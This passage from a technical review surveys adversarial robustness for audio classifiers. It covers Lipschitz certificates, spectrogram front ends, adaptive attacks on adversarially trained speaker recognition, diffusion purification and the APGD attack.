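Suppose the scores F have a known Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and the attacker adds noise of length r. The list of scores can then move by at most Lr. The attacker does best by splitting this movement equally, lowering the winner's score by Lr/√2 and raising the runner-up's by the same amount. The winner's lead shrinks by √2 · Lr, so the prediction cannot change while

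r < (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The right-hand side is the certificate, and computing it takes one forward pass.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 on 48,000 samples allows noise with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.002 × √48,000, or about 0.44. To certify its answer against all such noise, a classifier with L = 1 would need a lead of 0.44 × √2, or about 0.62. With L = 10, it would need 6.2. The certificate would also cover much noise that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot add, such as a loud click. This extra protection requires a larger lead, even when it isn't needed.

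A large lead for the top class over the runner-up doesn't guarantee robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network's lead fell slowly enough to certify its prediction within a distance of about 0.24.

Ordinary training does not suit such small leads. If 250 rival speakers tie and the true speaker leads them by 0.62, the softmax gives the true speaker a probability of only 0.7%, so the loss stays high even though the recording is already certified. Dividing the scores by a temperature t before the softmax can fix this. At t = 0.1, the same lead gives a probability of 66%. At a higher temperature, the leads must be larger for the loss to be low, which improves certified accuracy at large distances but lowers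 clean accuracy. Training can also subtract 0.62 from the true speaker's score, so that this speaker must still have the highest score after the subtraction.

Certified accuracy is the share of test recordings for which the network's prediction is both correct and certified at the chosen distance. Worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an attack. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can also be certified.

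The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a correct L, and programs have violated both assumptions. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small, so the certified distance is too large. Brau and colleagues also describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

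Randomised smoothing can certify any network, including transformers, but on audio it can require noise louder than the speech. It classifies many copies of a recording, each with fresh Gaussian noise of level σ, and takes a majority vote. If one class wins 99% of the votes, the certified distance is about 2.33σ, so certifying a distance of 0.44 requires σ to be about 0.19. For a recording with a level of 0.063, that noise is three times as loud as the speech, and hardly any classifier would still give one class 99% of the votes. The guarantee is also only probabilistic, because it is based on a sample of noisy copies.

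### The slope of the log-mel front end

A 1-Lipschitz network that reads log-mel spectrograms is not 1-Lipschitz from the waveform to the scores, because the network's bound must be multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the front end that computes the spectrograms.

The logarithm causes most of the trouble. In a simplified front end, each band contains a single frequency component with amplitude a, and the transform from samples to components preserves ℓ2 length. The log energy is ln(a²) = 2 ln a, with slope 2/a. The table compares a loud band with a quiet one when noise adds 0.0005 to each amplitude.

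| Band | Amplitude before | Amplitude after | Slope 2/a | Change in log energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.05 | 0.0505 | 40 | 0.02 |
| Quiet | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 4,000 | 1.39 |

The same noise changes the quiet band's value 70 times as much. The logarithm's slope grows without limit as the amplitude approaches zero, so a pure logarithm has no finite Lipschitz constant. Real front ends have overlapping frames and several components in each band, which changes the numbers, but quiet bands are still more sensitive to noise.

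Software usually avoids ln(0) by adding a small constant c to the energy. The slope of ln(a² + c) is largest at a = √c, where it equals 1/√c. This bound on the slope makes the front end's Lipschitz constant finite, but c then determines the lead that a 1-Lipschitz network after the front end would need for the 0.44 certificate.

| Constant c | Steepest slope | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 100,000 | 62,000 |
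| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 620 |
| 10⁻² | 10 | 6.2 |

Raising c lowers the slope but removes detail. At c = 10⁻⁶, the constant is four times the quiet band's energy, and at 10⁻² it is four times the loud band's. The bound is also looser than it needs to be for many recordings, because it uses the steepest slope everywhere, even when every band in a recording is loud.

Leaving out the logarithm and the squaring would solve the problem of slope. The amplitudes of two components never differ by more than the components themselves do, so a spectrogram of plain amplitudes has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its transform preserves length. A 1-Lipschitz classifier applied to it would again need a lead of only 0.62. But such a classifier could hardly use quiet sounds. Even over 300 frames, differences of 0.0005 in one band add up to an ℓ2 distance below 0.01, which is too small to produce that lead. Any robust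 classifier would face this limit, because noise within the budget could erase or imitate a sound that quiet. The logarithm helps a classifier on clean speech by amplifying quiet details, which an attacker can easily overwrite.

### What LipsAM proves about spectrogram networks

The closest work on audio is on networks that clean up recordings. Each cell of a complex spectrogram has an amplitude and a phase, and these networks change the amplitudes and keep the phases. The first *LipsAM* paper, from March 2026, shows that such a system may have no finite Lipschitz constant even if the network that changes the amplitudes is 1-Lipschitz.

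A network that adds 1 to every amplitude shows this. The inputs 0.001 and −0.001 have the same amplitude and opposite phases, and are 0.002 apart. Their outputs, 1.001 and −1.001, are 2.002 apart, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is 1,001. This ratio grows without bound as the inputs approach zero.

The longer *LipsAM* paper, from August 2026, proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient to prevent this. The amplitude network must be Lipschitz, and any cell with zero amplitude must keep zero amplitude. One way to meet the second condition is to cap the network's output at the original amplitude in each cell and set negative outputs to zero. If the amplitude network has Lipschitz constant L, the whole system then has a constant of at most √(L² + 1). A version that estimates the unwanted part and subtracts it has a bound of L + 1.

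Masking needs a different fix. A mask multiplies each amplitude by a number, typically between 0 and 1, so an amplitude of zero stays zero. The slope can still grow without limit, because a small change in the mask has a larger effect on a louder cell. The August paper makes the Lipschitz constant finite by forcing the mask to approach a fixed value as the amplitude grows.

Both papers apply these networks to dereverberation, the removal of room echo from speech, using an algorithm that runs the network repeatedly until the result stops changing. In the March experiment, two of the four conventional networks diverged, while all four LipsAM versions ran to the end. The best LipsAM network had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the best conventional one (20.6 dB against 18.0 dB) but a slightly lower PESQ score. The August paper used a different algorithm and proved that it converges. There,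 the conventional networks recovered the speech better than the constrained ones, even though their results never stopped changing, and the paper suggests that the Lipschitz constraints limited what its own networks could express.

Neither paper tests a classifier or an attack, and neither covers the mel bands or the logarithm. A classifier that uses only amplitudes does not have the phase problem, because it never puts the phases back. LipsAM could be useful as a denoiser in front of a certified classifier. With L = 1 in the amplitude network, the denoiser's bound is √2, so the lead needed for the 0.44 certificate rises from 0.62 to 0.88.

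### The case against Lipschitz constants, and the replies

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued that layer-by-layer bounds restrict what a network can represent. Their example is the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). In the ℓ∞ norm, the first layer has a constant of 1 and the last layer, which adds two numbers, has a constant of 2. The product is 2, so every certificate computed from it is half as large as one computed from the true constant.

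No arrangement of plain ReLU layers can represent |x| with a layer-by-layer bound below 2. Huster and colleagues follow a network's output along a straight line through the input space, add up the sizes of all the changes in its slope, and add the size of the slope at each end. They prove that this total is at most 2k if the network's layer-by-layer bound is k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite k is enough to approximate it closely along its whole length.

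In Huster and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, penalising the product of the layer constants enlarged the certified distances at first, but stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, so the researchers attributed the weakness to the networks' limited expressive power rather than to overfitting.

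Despite the paper's title, they did not reject Lipschitz constants as such. They proved that if inputs of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly and tolerates any change smaller than c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 0.392 in the ℓ∞ norm from the nearest image of another class, so in principle a classifier could have a certified radius of 0.196 on those images, about six times the limit of 8/255 usually used in tests.

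The distances between speech recordings would not rule out certificates either. Two unrelated three-second recordings with a level of 0.063 are about 19.5 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and a certificate of 0.44 requires a distance of only 0.88 between examples of different classes. But two recordings by the same speaker are typically just as far apart. The function in the proof assigns classes by distance to the nearest training example, and Huster and colleagues expect it to generalise poorly.

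Later work has largely answered the objection about representation. Brau and colleagues describe GroupSort, an activation function from 2019 that sorts small groups of numbers instead of setting negative ones to zero. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x and −x, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer selects it. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is also 1. These networks can approximate any Lipschitz function without inflating the bound, but the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not directly apply to the ℓ2 norm used for most certificates.

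ReLU can also work if the layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. One such layer computes x − 2 · max(x, 0), which equals −|x|, and its design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. A 2025 proof shows that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region. A speaker classifier has one output per speaker, and according to Brau and colleagues, the case with several outputs is still open.

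These proofs show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. Recent image results suggest that the amount of training data is now a major limit. One study found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% certified accuracy, and generated images have added up to 8%. Gains from extra data indicate poor generalisation, which was not the main problem in the 2018 experiments.

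### Layer penalties added to adversarial training

Bounds on layers can also help without producing a certificate. In *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) added a penalty to adversarial training that is proportional to the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Lipschitz bounds. This sum equals the logarithm of the bounds' product, so the penalty applies to the bound on the whole network.

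To make the penalty faster to compute, they derived a new bound for convolutional layers, LipBound, and estimated it by evaluating a formula on a small grid of points. This took about 0.5 milliseconds per layer, compared with more than 4 milliseconds for ten steps of the power method. On average, the estimates were 1% to 2% below the true value. This error does not matter for a penalty, but a certificate would need a correction for the points between those on the grid.

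They trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. The PGD test used 200 steps and ten random starts, and the Carlini-Wagner test had an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

| Training on CIFAR-10 (Araujo and colleagues) | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| PGD-10 with power-method penalty | 78.8% | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| PGD-10 with LipBound penalty | 80.8% | 45.7% | 43.8% |

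The LipBound penalty raised accuracy under PGD by 3.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. It raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack by 10.4 points, which makes sense because the penalty limits slopes measured in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, with five PGD steps in training, the stronger of two penalties raised clean accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9% and accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 from 25.1% to 25.9%.

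More data and computation have since brought much larger improvements in adversarial training on images. Brau and colleagues report that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved by a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure is accuracy under attack and is not a certified lower bound.

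## Adaptive attacks on adversarially trained speaker recognition

In 2022, Chen and colleagues measured how far attackers can lower a speaker classifier's robust accuracy by tuning their attacks to its defence. Robust accuracy fell from 53.8% to 47.0% for a network trained with PGD-10, and from 85.5% to 60.6% for one that also compressed its features at random.

Chen and colleagues began with 22 transformations that alter a recording or its features before classification, such as smoothing, MP3 compression and added noise. Many of these stop an attacker who is unaware of them. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this the minimum requirement for a feasible defence. Adding random noise at an SNR of 16 dB, for example, left a ten-speaker system 81.2% accurate under ordinary PGD-100, but Chen and colleagues judged this defence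 ineffective once the attack took the noise into account.

### Getting gradients through random and non-differentiable steps

A randomised defence changes the same recording differently each time it runs. The gradient from one run reflects that run's random choices, which will probably not recur when the attacker submits the recording. An evaluator therefore attacks the average loss over many random draws:

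L_avg(x′) = (1/R) · Σᵣ L( gᵣ(x′), y )

Here gᵣ is the defence with the random choices of draw r, and R is the number of draws. At each PGD step, the attacker passes the current recording through the defended network R times, averages the R gradients and moves every sample in the direction of the sign of its average gradient. This method is called expectation over transformation.

The number of draws matters because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true average gradient for one sample is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. One draw then gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 50 draws raises this to 76%, and averaging 275 raises it to 95%. An evaluator who uses too few draws will overestimate the defence's robustness, because the attack often moves samples in the wrong direction.

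Rounding blocks gradients even without randomness. One of the 22 transformations rounds every 16-bit sample to the nearest multiple of 512. A budget of 0.002 lets the attacker change each sample by only about 65, so most samples round to the same value with or without the attacker's noise. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow.

Attackers usually get a gradient through the rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation. They compute the loss with the real rounding but replace it with a smooth function when they backpropagate. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If rounding turns a sample of 700 into 512, the attacker computes the gradient at 512 and applies it to the original 700.

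This works if the transformation's output stays close to its input. Against MP3 and AAC compression with a variable bit rate, which alter the waveform only slightly, the identity substitute lowered accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack by 59.8 and 70.1 points. It did not break compression with a constant bit rate, which changes the waveform more and shifts it in time. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the substitute and suggest aligning the two waveforms or finding a better approximation, so the result is weak evidence that such compression is secure. Adversarial training also needs gradients through the transformation, so Chen and colleagues left speech compression out of theirs.

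### PGD-10 training without a transformation

A network that relies only on adversarial training is differentiable and always gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker doesn't need to approximate gradients or average over randomness. An attack with a poorly chosen step size, step count, loss or norm can still make the network look more robust than it is.

Chen and colleagues tested this on AudioNet, a one-dimensional convolutional network that Jati and colleagues had also used. They trained it on 25,652 LibriSpeech recordings by 251 speakers and tested it on another 2,887. The ℓ∞ attacks below used ε = 0.002 and a step size of ε/5. FAKEBOB is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs.

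| Attack (Chen and colleagues) | Undefended | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| FGSM | 19.61% | 75.20% |
| PGD-10 | 0% | 58.19% |
| PGD-100 | 0% | 53.83% |
| 100-step PGD with the margin loss | 0% | 55.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 1 | 0% | 0% |
| FAKEBOB | 0.35% | 85.63% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The number of attack steps and the choice of loss made little difference. Increasing the steps from 10 to 100 lowered the trained network's accuracy by 4.4 points, and the margin loss did slightly less damage than cross-entropy.

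Step size mattered more. With steps of ε/5, a sample at the perturbation limit ε moves back by a fifth of that limit whenever its gradient changes sign, so the attack can oscillate without settling. Chen and colleagues tested steps from ε/5 down to ε/100 on 1,000 randomly chosen test recordings. The attack was strongest with steps of ε/40, which reduced accuracy to 47.0%. Smaller steps were less effective, perhaps because at ε/100 a sample reaches the limit only if all 100 steps go in the same direction.

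The drop from 53.83% to 47.0% reflects both the new step size and the smaller test set. Randomly selecting 1,000 recordings typically shifts such a figure by less than 3 points either way, so most of the drop probably comes from the new step size. A longer run with small steps might lower accuracy further. In the experiment that varied the number of steps, using more than 100 did not strengthen the attack, but that experiment used the larger step of ε/5 and the network with feature compression.

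The change of norm had a much larger effect. The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack, which has no fixed budget, left no recording correctly classified. But PGD training forced the attacker to use noise with about nine times the amplitude, with an average SNR of 37.0 dB against 55.9 dB for the undefended network. The 9% that Jati and colleagues found under this kind of attack had left it unclear whether training helped at all, but it clearly helped on this network.

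The network is still much weaker under ℓ2 than its ℓ∞ results suggest. For a recording with a level of 0.063, noise at 37 dB has a level of about 0.0009, less than half that of noise that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 at every sample. PGD-100 can use the full budget but fails on more than half of the recordings. The difference is probably due in large part to the ℓ2 attacker's ability to make changes larger than 0.002 at the samples where they do the most harm. Some of the ℓ2 examples may also lie inside the ℓ∞ budget, in which case PGD missed them. The paper does not report the largest change to any sample, which would show whether they do.

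The Kenansville attack breaks a recording into components, rebuilds it from only some of them, and searches for the smallest loss of detail that changes the classifier's prediction. It does not add noise along a gradient. PGD training gave no protection against it, and accuracy was 0.03%, or one correct prediction in 2,887. Chen and colleagues then trained on Kenansville examples, which also failed to help and greatly lowered clean accuracy. They suggested a Lipschitz penalty, such as the ALR that Jati and colleagues tested, but left this to future work.

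### Adding randomised feature compression

Chen and colleagues next built transformations into the network and repeated the adversarial training. The one that helped most was their own method, feature compression. One second of speech gives about 100 frames of features, which feature compression reduces to 20 as follows:

1. Pick 20 of the frames at random as starting centres.
2. Assign every frame to its nearest centre.
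3. Replace each centre with the average of its frames, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Pass the 20 averages to the rest of the network.

With different random starts, the k-means clustering algorithm can produce different groups in a different order, so the attacker can't predict exactly what the network will receive.

The table compares six transformations, each combined with PGD-10 training. The attacks used substitute gradients for quantisation (the rounding described above) and averaged over 50 draws for the two random methods.

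| Added to PGD-10 training (Chen and colleagues) | Clean | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | SNR of the ℓ2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.67% | 53.83% | 0% | 37.0 dB |
| Average smoothing | 93.59% | 43.12% | 0% | 35.5 dB |
| Median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 0% | 37.9 dB |
| Downsampling | 95.32% | 44.06% | 0% | 36.2 dB |
| Quantisation | 95.74% | 64.08% | 0.7% | 46.6 dB |
| Random noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 9.3% | 36.2 dB |
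| Feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% | 96.0% | 29.9 dB |

Adding smoothing or downsampling to adversarial training made the network less robust. Adding quantisation raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 10 points, but the ℓ2 attack then succeeded with noise almost 10 dB quieter than without it. Part of the gain under PGD may therefore come from poor substitute gradients rather than greater robustness.

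Feature compression appeared to beat plain adversarial training by almost 32 percentage points in accuracy under PGD-100. But its 96.0% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was suspicious, because that attack has no limit on its noise and should eventually succeed. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of unbounded attacks as one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

The likely cause is the low confidence margin, κ = 1. The attack stops just past the decision boundary, and the next random draw can move the recording back to the correct side. When Chen and colleagues raised κ to 25, the attack succeeded on nearly every recording, but the noise was very loud, with an SNR of 15.6 dB. They count this in favour of the defence, but some of the loudness comes from the higher κ, since raising κ from 0 to 20 made the noise 11 dB louder even on their undefended ten-speaker system. A fair comparison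 would also attack the plain adversarially trained network with κ = 25.

They also tuned PGD against feature compression, using 1,000 test recordings. Accuracy kept falling until the attack averaged over 275 draws, compared with 50 in the first test, against random noise. With 100 steps of size ε/20 and 275 draws per step, accuracy settled at 60.62%.

| PGD attack (Chen and colleagues) | PGD-10 training | With feature compression | Difference |
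|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 2,887 recordings | 53.83% | 85.50% | 31.67 points |
| Tuned test, 1,000 recordings | 47.0% | 60.62% | 13.62 points |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared in the tuned test, even though the first test was already adaptive. The remaining 13.6-point difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test recordings, but it may vary between training runs, and the tuned test covered only PGD with one loss. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the random compression, which varies the training data much as data augmentation does. The rise in clean accuracy from 95.67% to 97.81% fits this explanation.

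They also stress how much computation the attack requires. Each recording takes 275 × 100 = 27,500 queries to the model, compared with 100 against a model with plain adversarial training. The attack is still feasible, because each query in this test is a gradient calculation on the attacker's own copy of the network, and Carlini and Wagner's original settings allowed 200,000 optimisation steps per example. Adversarial training also took more computation because Chen and colleagues averaged over ten draws, so each ten-step inner attack needed 100 gradient calculations instead of ten.

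Randomness also gives an attacker extra chances if the system allows repeated attempts. An example that fools the classifier on 20% of independent draws has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions. Accuracy on a single submission does not measure this risk.

### Why three groups got different robust accuracies

Jati et al., Pal et al. and Chen et al. each trained a small convolutional network on 251 LibriSpeech speakers, using PGD-10 adversarial training at ε = 0.002. The networks' robust accuracies range from 43% to about 75%.

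| | Jati and colleagues | Pal and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
| Training epochs | 30 | 200 | 300 |
| PGD steps in the test | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean accuracy, undefended | 94% | 99.55% | 99.06% |
| Clean accuracy, PGD-10 training | 92% | 97.30% | 95.67% |
| Robust accuracy | 43% | 75.55% | 53.83% |

The number of attack steps can explain little of the spread. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by about 5 points in Jati and colleagues' experiment and by 4.4 points in Chen and colleagues'. Pal and colleagues' network would therefore probably still score above 70% under PGD-100 with the same step size. Tuning the step size lowered accuracy by another 7 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and it could lower the other two figures by more or less than that.

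Longer training may account for part of the gap between 43% and 54%, since both groups used Adam and tested with 100 steps. It cannot explain why Pal and colleagues did best with 200 epochs. Their optimiser or learning-rate schedule may have produced a better network. The three groups rank in the same order by robust accuracy as by clean accuracy, with and without adversarial training. This suggests that the networks differed in general quality, not only in how well they learned to resist attacks, though three results are too few to establish a pattern.

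The mix of training recordings is another possible cause. Jati et al. and Pal et al. gave clean and attacked recordings equal weight, while the training formula in Chen et al. includes only attacked ones. Finding the cause would require changing these settings one at a time and testing every network with the same tuned attack. Until then, a new defence that beats the 43% may do so only because of better training settings, so it needs to be compared with a PGD-trained baseline from the same laboratory.

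### Diffusion purification as an alternative

Purification cleans each recording before classification and leaves the classifier's weights alone. AudioPure, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, uses a diffusion model that was originally built to generate speech. It first mixes the attacked recording x′ with Gaussian noise z:

x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

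The number a is just below 1 for light noise and falls as the noise increases. The model then removes the noise in small steps. If the purifier works, the noise it adds masks the attacker's, and the denoising steps recover ordinary speech.

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on the spoken digits zero to nine, using three of the model's 200 noise steps. For comparison, they trained a classifier on data in which half of the recordings had been attacked with PGD-10 at ε = 0.002. All the PGD attacks were adapted to the defence.

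| Defence (Wu and colleagues) | Clean | PGD-100, ℓ∞ | PGD-100, ℓ2 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| PGD-10 adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure did better under both white-box attacks, and adversarial training did better on clean recordings and under FAKEBOB. The 71% is for telling ten digits apart, so it is not comparable with the speaker results, which are for telling 251 people apart.

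The ℓ2 column reports a test at a fixed budget, which the speaker experiments lacked. The budget of 0.253 equals 0.002 × √16,000, so on a one-second clip of 16,000 samples this attacker can add any noise that the ℓ∞ attacker can, and can also concentrate the noise in fewer samples. The classifier trained on ℓ∞ noise was still 65% accurate under this attack, so most of its robustness on this task carried over to ℓ2.

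The same study also tested a penalty related to the Lipschitz penalties, which penalised the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. At the best of four penalty strengths, the network scored 91% on clean recordings and 18% under PGD-70, compared with 72% for adversarial training. This is consistent with ALR's failure on speaker recognition, although the Jacobian penalty, unlike ALR, does not search for the steepest direction.

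The best amount of noise to add depends on the size of the attack. At ε = 0.002, AudioPure was 94% accurate under PGD-10 with one noise step but only 67% with ten, because the extra noise also erased the speech. At ε = 0.016, one step gave no protection, and five steps gave the best result, 69%. The defender must therefore guess the size of the attacker's perturbation, much as in adversarial training, but can change the number of steps without retraining.

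### Doubts about the purification results

To attack AudioPure, Wu and colleagues had to backpropagate through its denoising steps. They used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results backwards instead of storing them. The method gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

Tests on images soon showed that evaluating a purifier with the adjoint method can make it look much stronger than it is. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) tested DiffPure, the image defence on which AudioPure is modelled, by propagating gradients directly through the denoising steps. It reported 46.84% robust accuracy, 27.54 percentage points below the figure reported with the adjoint method. On CIFAR-10, *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered the robust accuracy of the same kind of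 purification from 70.64% to 46.88%.

Later papers reached the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with averaging over random draws and again found less robustness than originally claimed. *ADBM* (2024) described even the improved attacks as insufficient and reported robustness between 42% and 49% in its own test, depending on the amount of noise. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) repeated the warning that the adjoint method tends to overestimate robustness.

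AudioPure's 84% therefore needs a new test. It leads adversarial training by 13 points under the ℓ∞ attack, but attacks with better gradients lowered the image purifiers' accuracy by about twice that much. AudioPure's accuracy may fall less, since it runs only three denoising steps where DiffPure runs dozens. Backpropagating directly through so few steps should also need little memory. Wu and colleagues averaged gradients over random draws and found that more draws hardly changed the result, but averaging cannot correct an error that the adjoint method makes on every draw.

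Purifiers can also fail outside the usual norm budgets. In *TARO* (2026), two standard image purifiers fell to 0.0% robust accuracy against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes resembling natural variation in images. Kenansville exposed a similar gap in PGD training, since neither defence was designed for the type of change it faced.

Later research on speech suggests the denoising may be unnecessary. In 2026, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* compared the full AudioPure process with a version that adds noise without removing it. Under a 50-step attack, a speaker verification system had nearly the same error rates with either version. The paper's method therefore skips the slow denoising and trains a small network to choose the noise for each recording. It processes one second of audio in about 14 milliseconds.

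If most of the protection comes from noise, the obvious attack is to average over random draws, as it was for the random noise that Chen and colleagues tested. If the waveform model shares the noise schedule of Wu and colleagues' spectrogram model, three steps would add noise with a level of about 0.025, or about 12 times the attacker's limit of 0.002 per sample. The 2026 paper reports tests against attackers who know the defence, and describes its method as competitive with other purifiers in balancing robustness, clean performance and speed.

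*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a system that protects detectors of synthetic speech while trying to avoid damaging clean recordings. The system first purifies each recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score changes. If the change is small, the detector receives the original recording. If it is large, the system applies stronger purification. An attacker who knows this can look for noise that fools the detector while keeping the score stable under light purification.

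Kayhan and Yan report that the defence remains effective against an adaptive attack. The purifier adds fresh random noise each time it runs, so the attack's strength depends on how many draws of that noise it averages over. An attack on feature compression needed 275 draws before accuracy stopped falling. An attack on a diffusion purifier may need fewer, but the only way to find out how many are enough is to test with increasing numbers of draws.

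## Adversarial training for environmental sounds

The speaker experiments used audiobook readings, which differ little in loudness, so ε = 0.002 allowed noise of similar relative loudness in most of them. Collections of environmental sounds contain both sirens and crickets, and noise too quiet to hear over a siren can drown out a cricket. Sallo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, trained environmental sound classifiers on spectrograms attacked with FGSM and lost a good deal of clean accuracy. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, used a stronger attack and limited the noise differently, by setting the budget as an SNR. They report no loss of clean accuracy.

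### Six networks trained on FGSM examples

Sallo and colleagues used two public collections. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, such as animal noises and household sounds. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes, such as drilling and car horns.

They turned the clips into four kinds of spectrogram and trained six network designs on them. The most accurate was ResNet-56, a 56-layer network with residual connections, trained on a discrete wavelet transform with a tonnetz chromagram appended. The wavelet transform measures high pitches over short stretches of time and low pitches over long ones, while an ordinary spectrogram uses frames of one length. The chromagram adds a description of the harmony, which may help with sirens and birdsong but seems less relevant to sounds like a drill.

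The researchers chose FGSM for adversarial training because stronger attacks would have taken too much computation. The training lowered clean accuracy by 6.89 to 29.12 points, depending on the network, the representation and the dataset. Across six attacks, some targeted and some untargeted, the perturbations needed to fool the networks were 1.37 to 2.89 times as large after adversarial training as before. With no limit on the perturbation, attacks could still fool the adversarially trained networks more than 90% of the time.

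This is a small gain for the loss in clean accuracy. On speaker identification, PGD-10 training lowered the clean accuracy of Chen and colleagues' network by 3.4 points and forced the Carlini-Wagner attack to use about nine times the amplitude. That attack changed the waveform, so the two ratios are not on the same scale, but the gap in clean accuracy is large enough to question whether the computation saved by using FGSM was worth it.

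The size of the experiment explains the choice of FGSM. Six networks, four representations and two datasets make 48 combinations, and by the count used earlier for speaker networks, switching them all to PGD-10 would quadruple the computation. Also training one of them with PGD-10, as a check, would have added about 8%. FGSM training can leave a network with no protection against attacks with more steps, as it did on speaker identification, and the check would have shown how much protection was lost here by not using PGD-10.

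The ratios may also overstate the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose that four clips need perturbations of 1, 1, 2 and 4 to fool an undefended network, an average of 2. If adversarial training makes the network misclassify the first two clips even when they are clean, and changes nothing else, only the last two are left to attack. Their average is 3, so the ratio is 1.5 although no clip has become harder to attack. This effect could be large when clean accuracy falls by as much as 29 points. Comparing only the clips that both networks classify correctly when clean would remove it.

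### How APGD sets its own step size

The attack that Lu and colleagues used in training is Auto-PGD, or APGD. It comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, and its purpose there was to test defences. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and Chen and colleagues had to find the best one for their speaker network, ε/40, by trial. APGD adjusts the step during the attack:

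1. Start with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole budget.
2. At each step, follow the gradient and project the result back into the budget. Then combine three-quarters of this move with a quarter of the previous one, and project again.
3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the previous checkpoint left it unchanged and the highest loss has not risen since.
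5. After each halving, return to the remembered point and continue from there.

In a 100-step attack, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The early steps are long and explore the budget, and the later ones refine the best point. The steps stay long if the loss keeps rising. If the attack halves its step at every checkpoint, it takes its final few steps at ε/64, so it can reach steps as small as Chen and colleagues needed without a manual search.

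Each APGD step needs one forward and one backward pass, like a PGD step, so the better schedule adds almost no computation. But the improvement over a well-chosen fixed step is modest. The AutoAttack paper compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ noise. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

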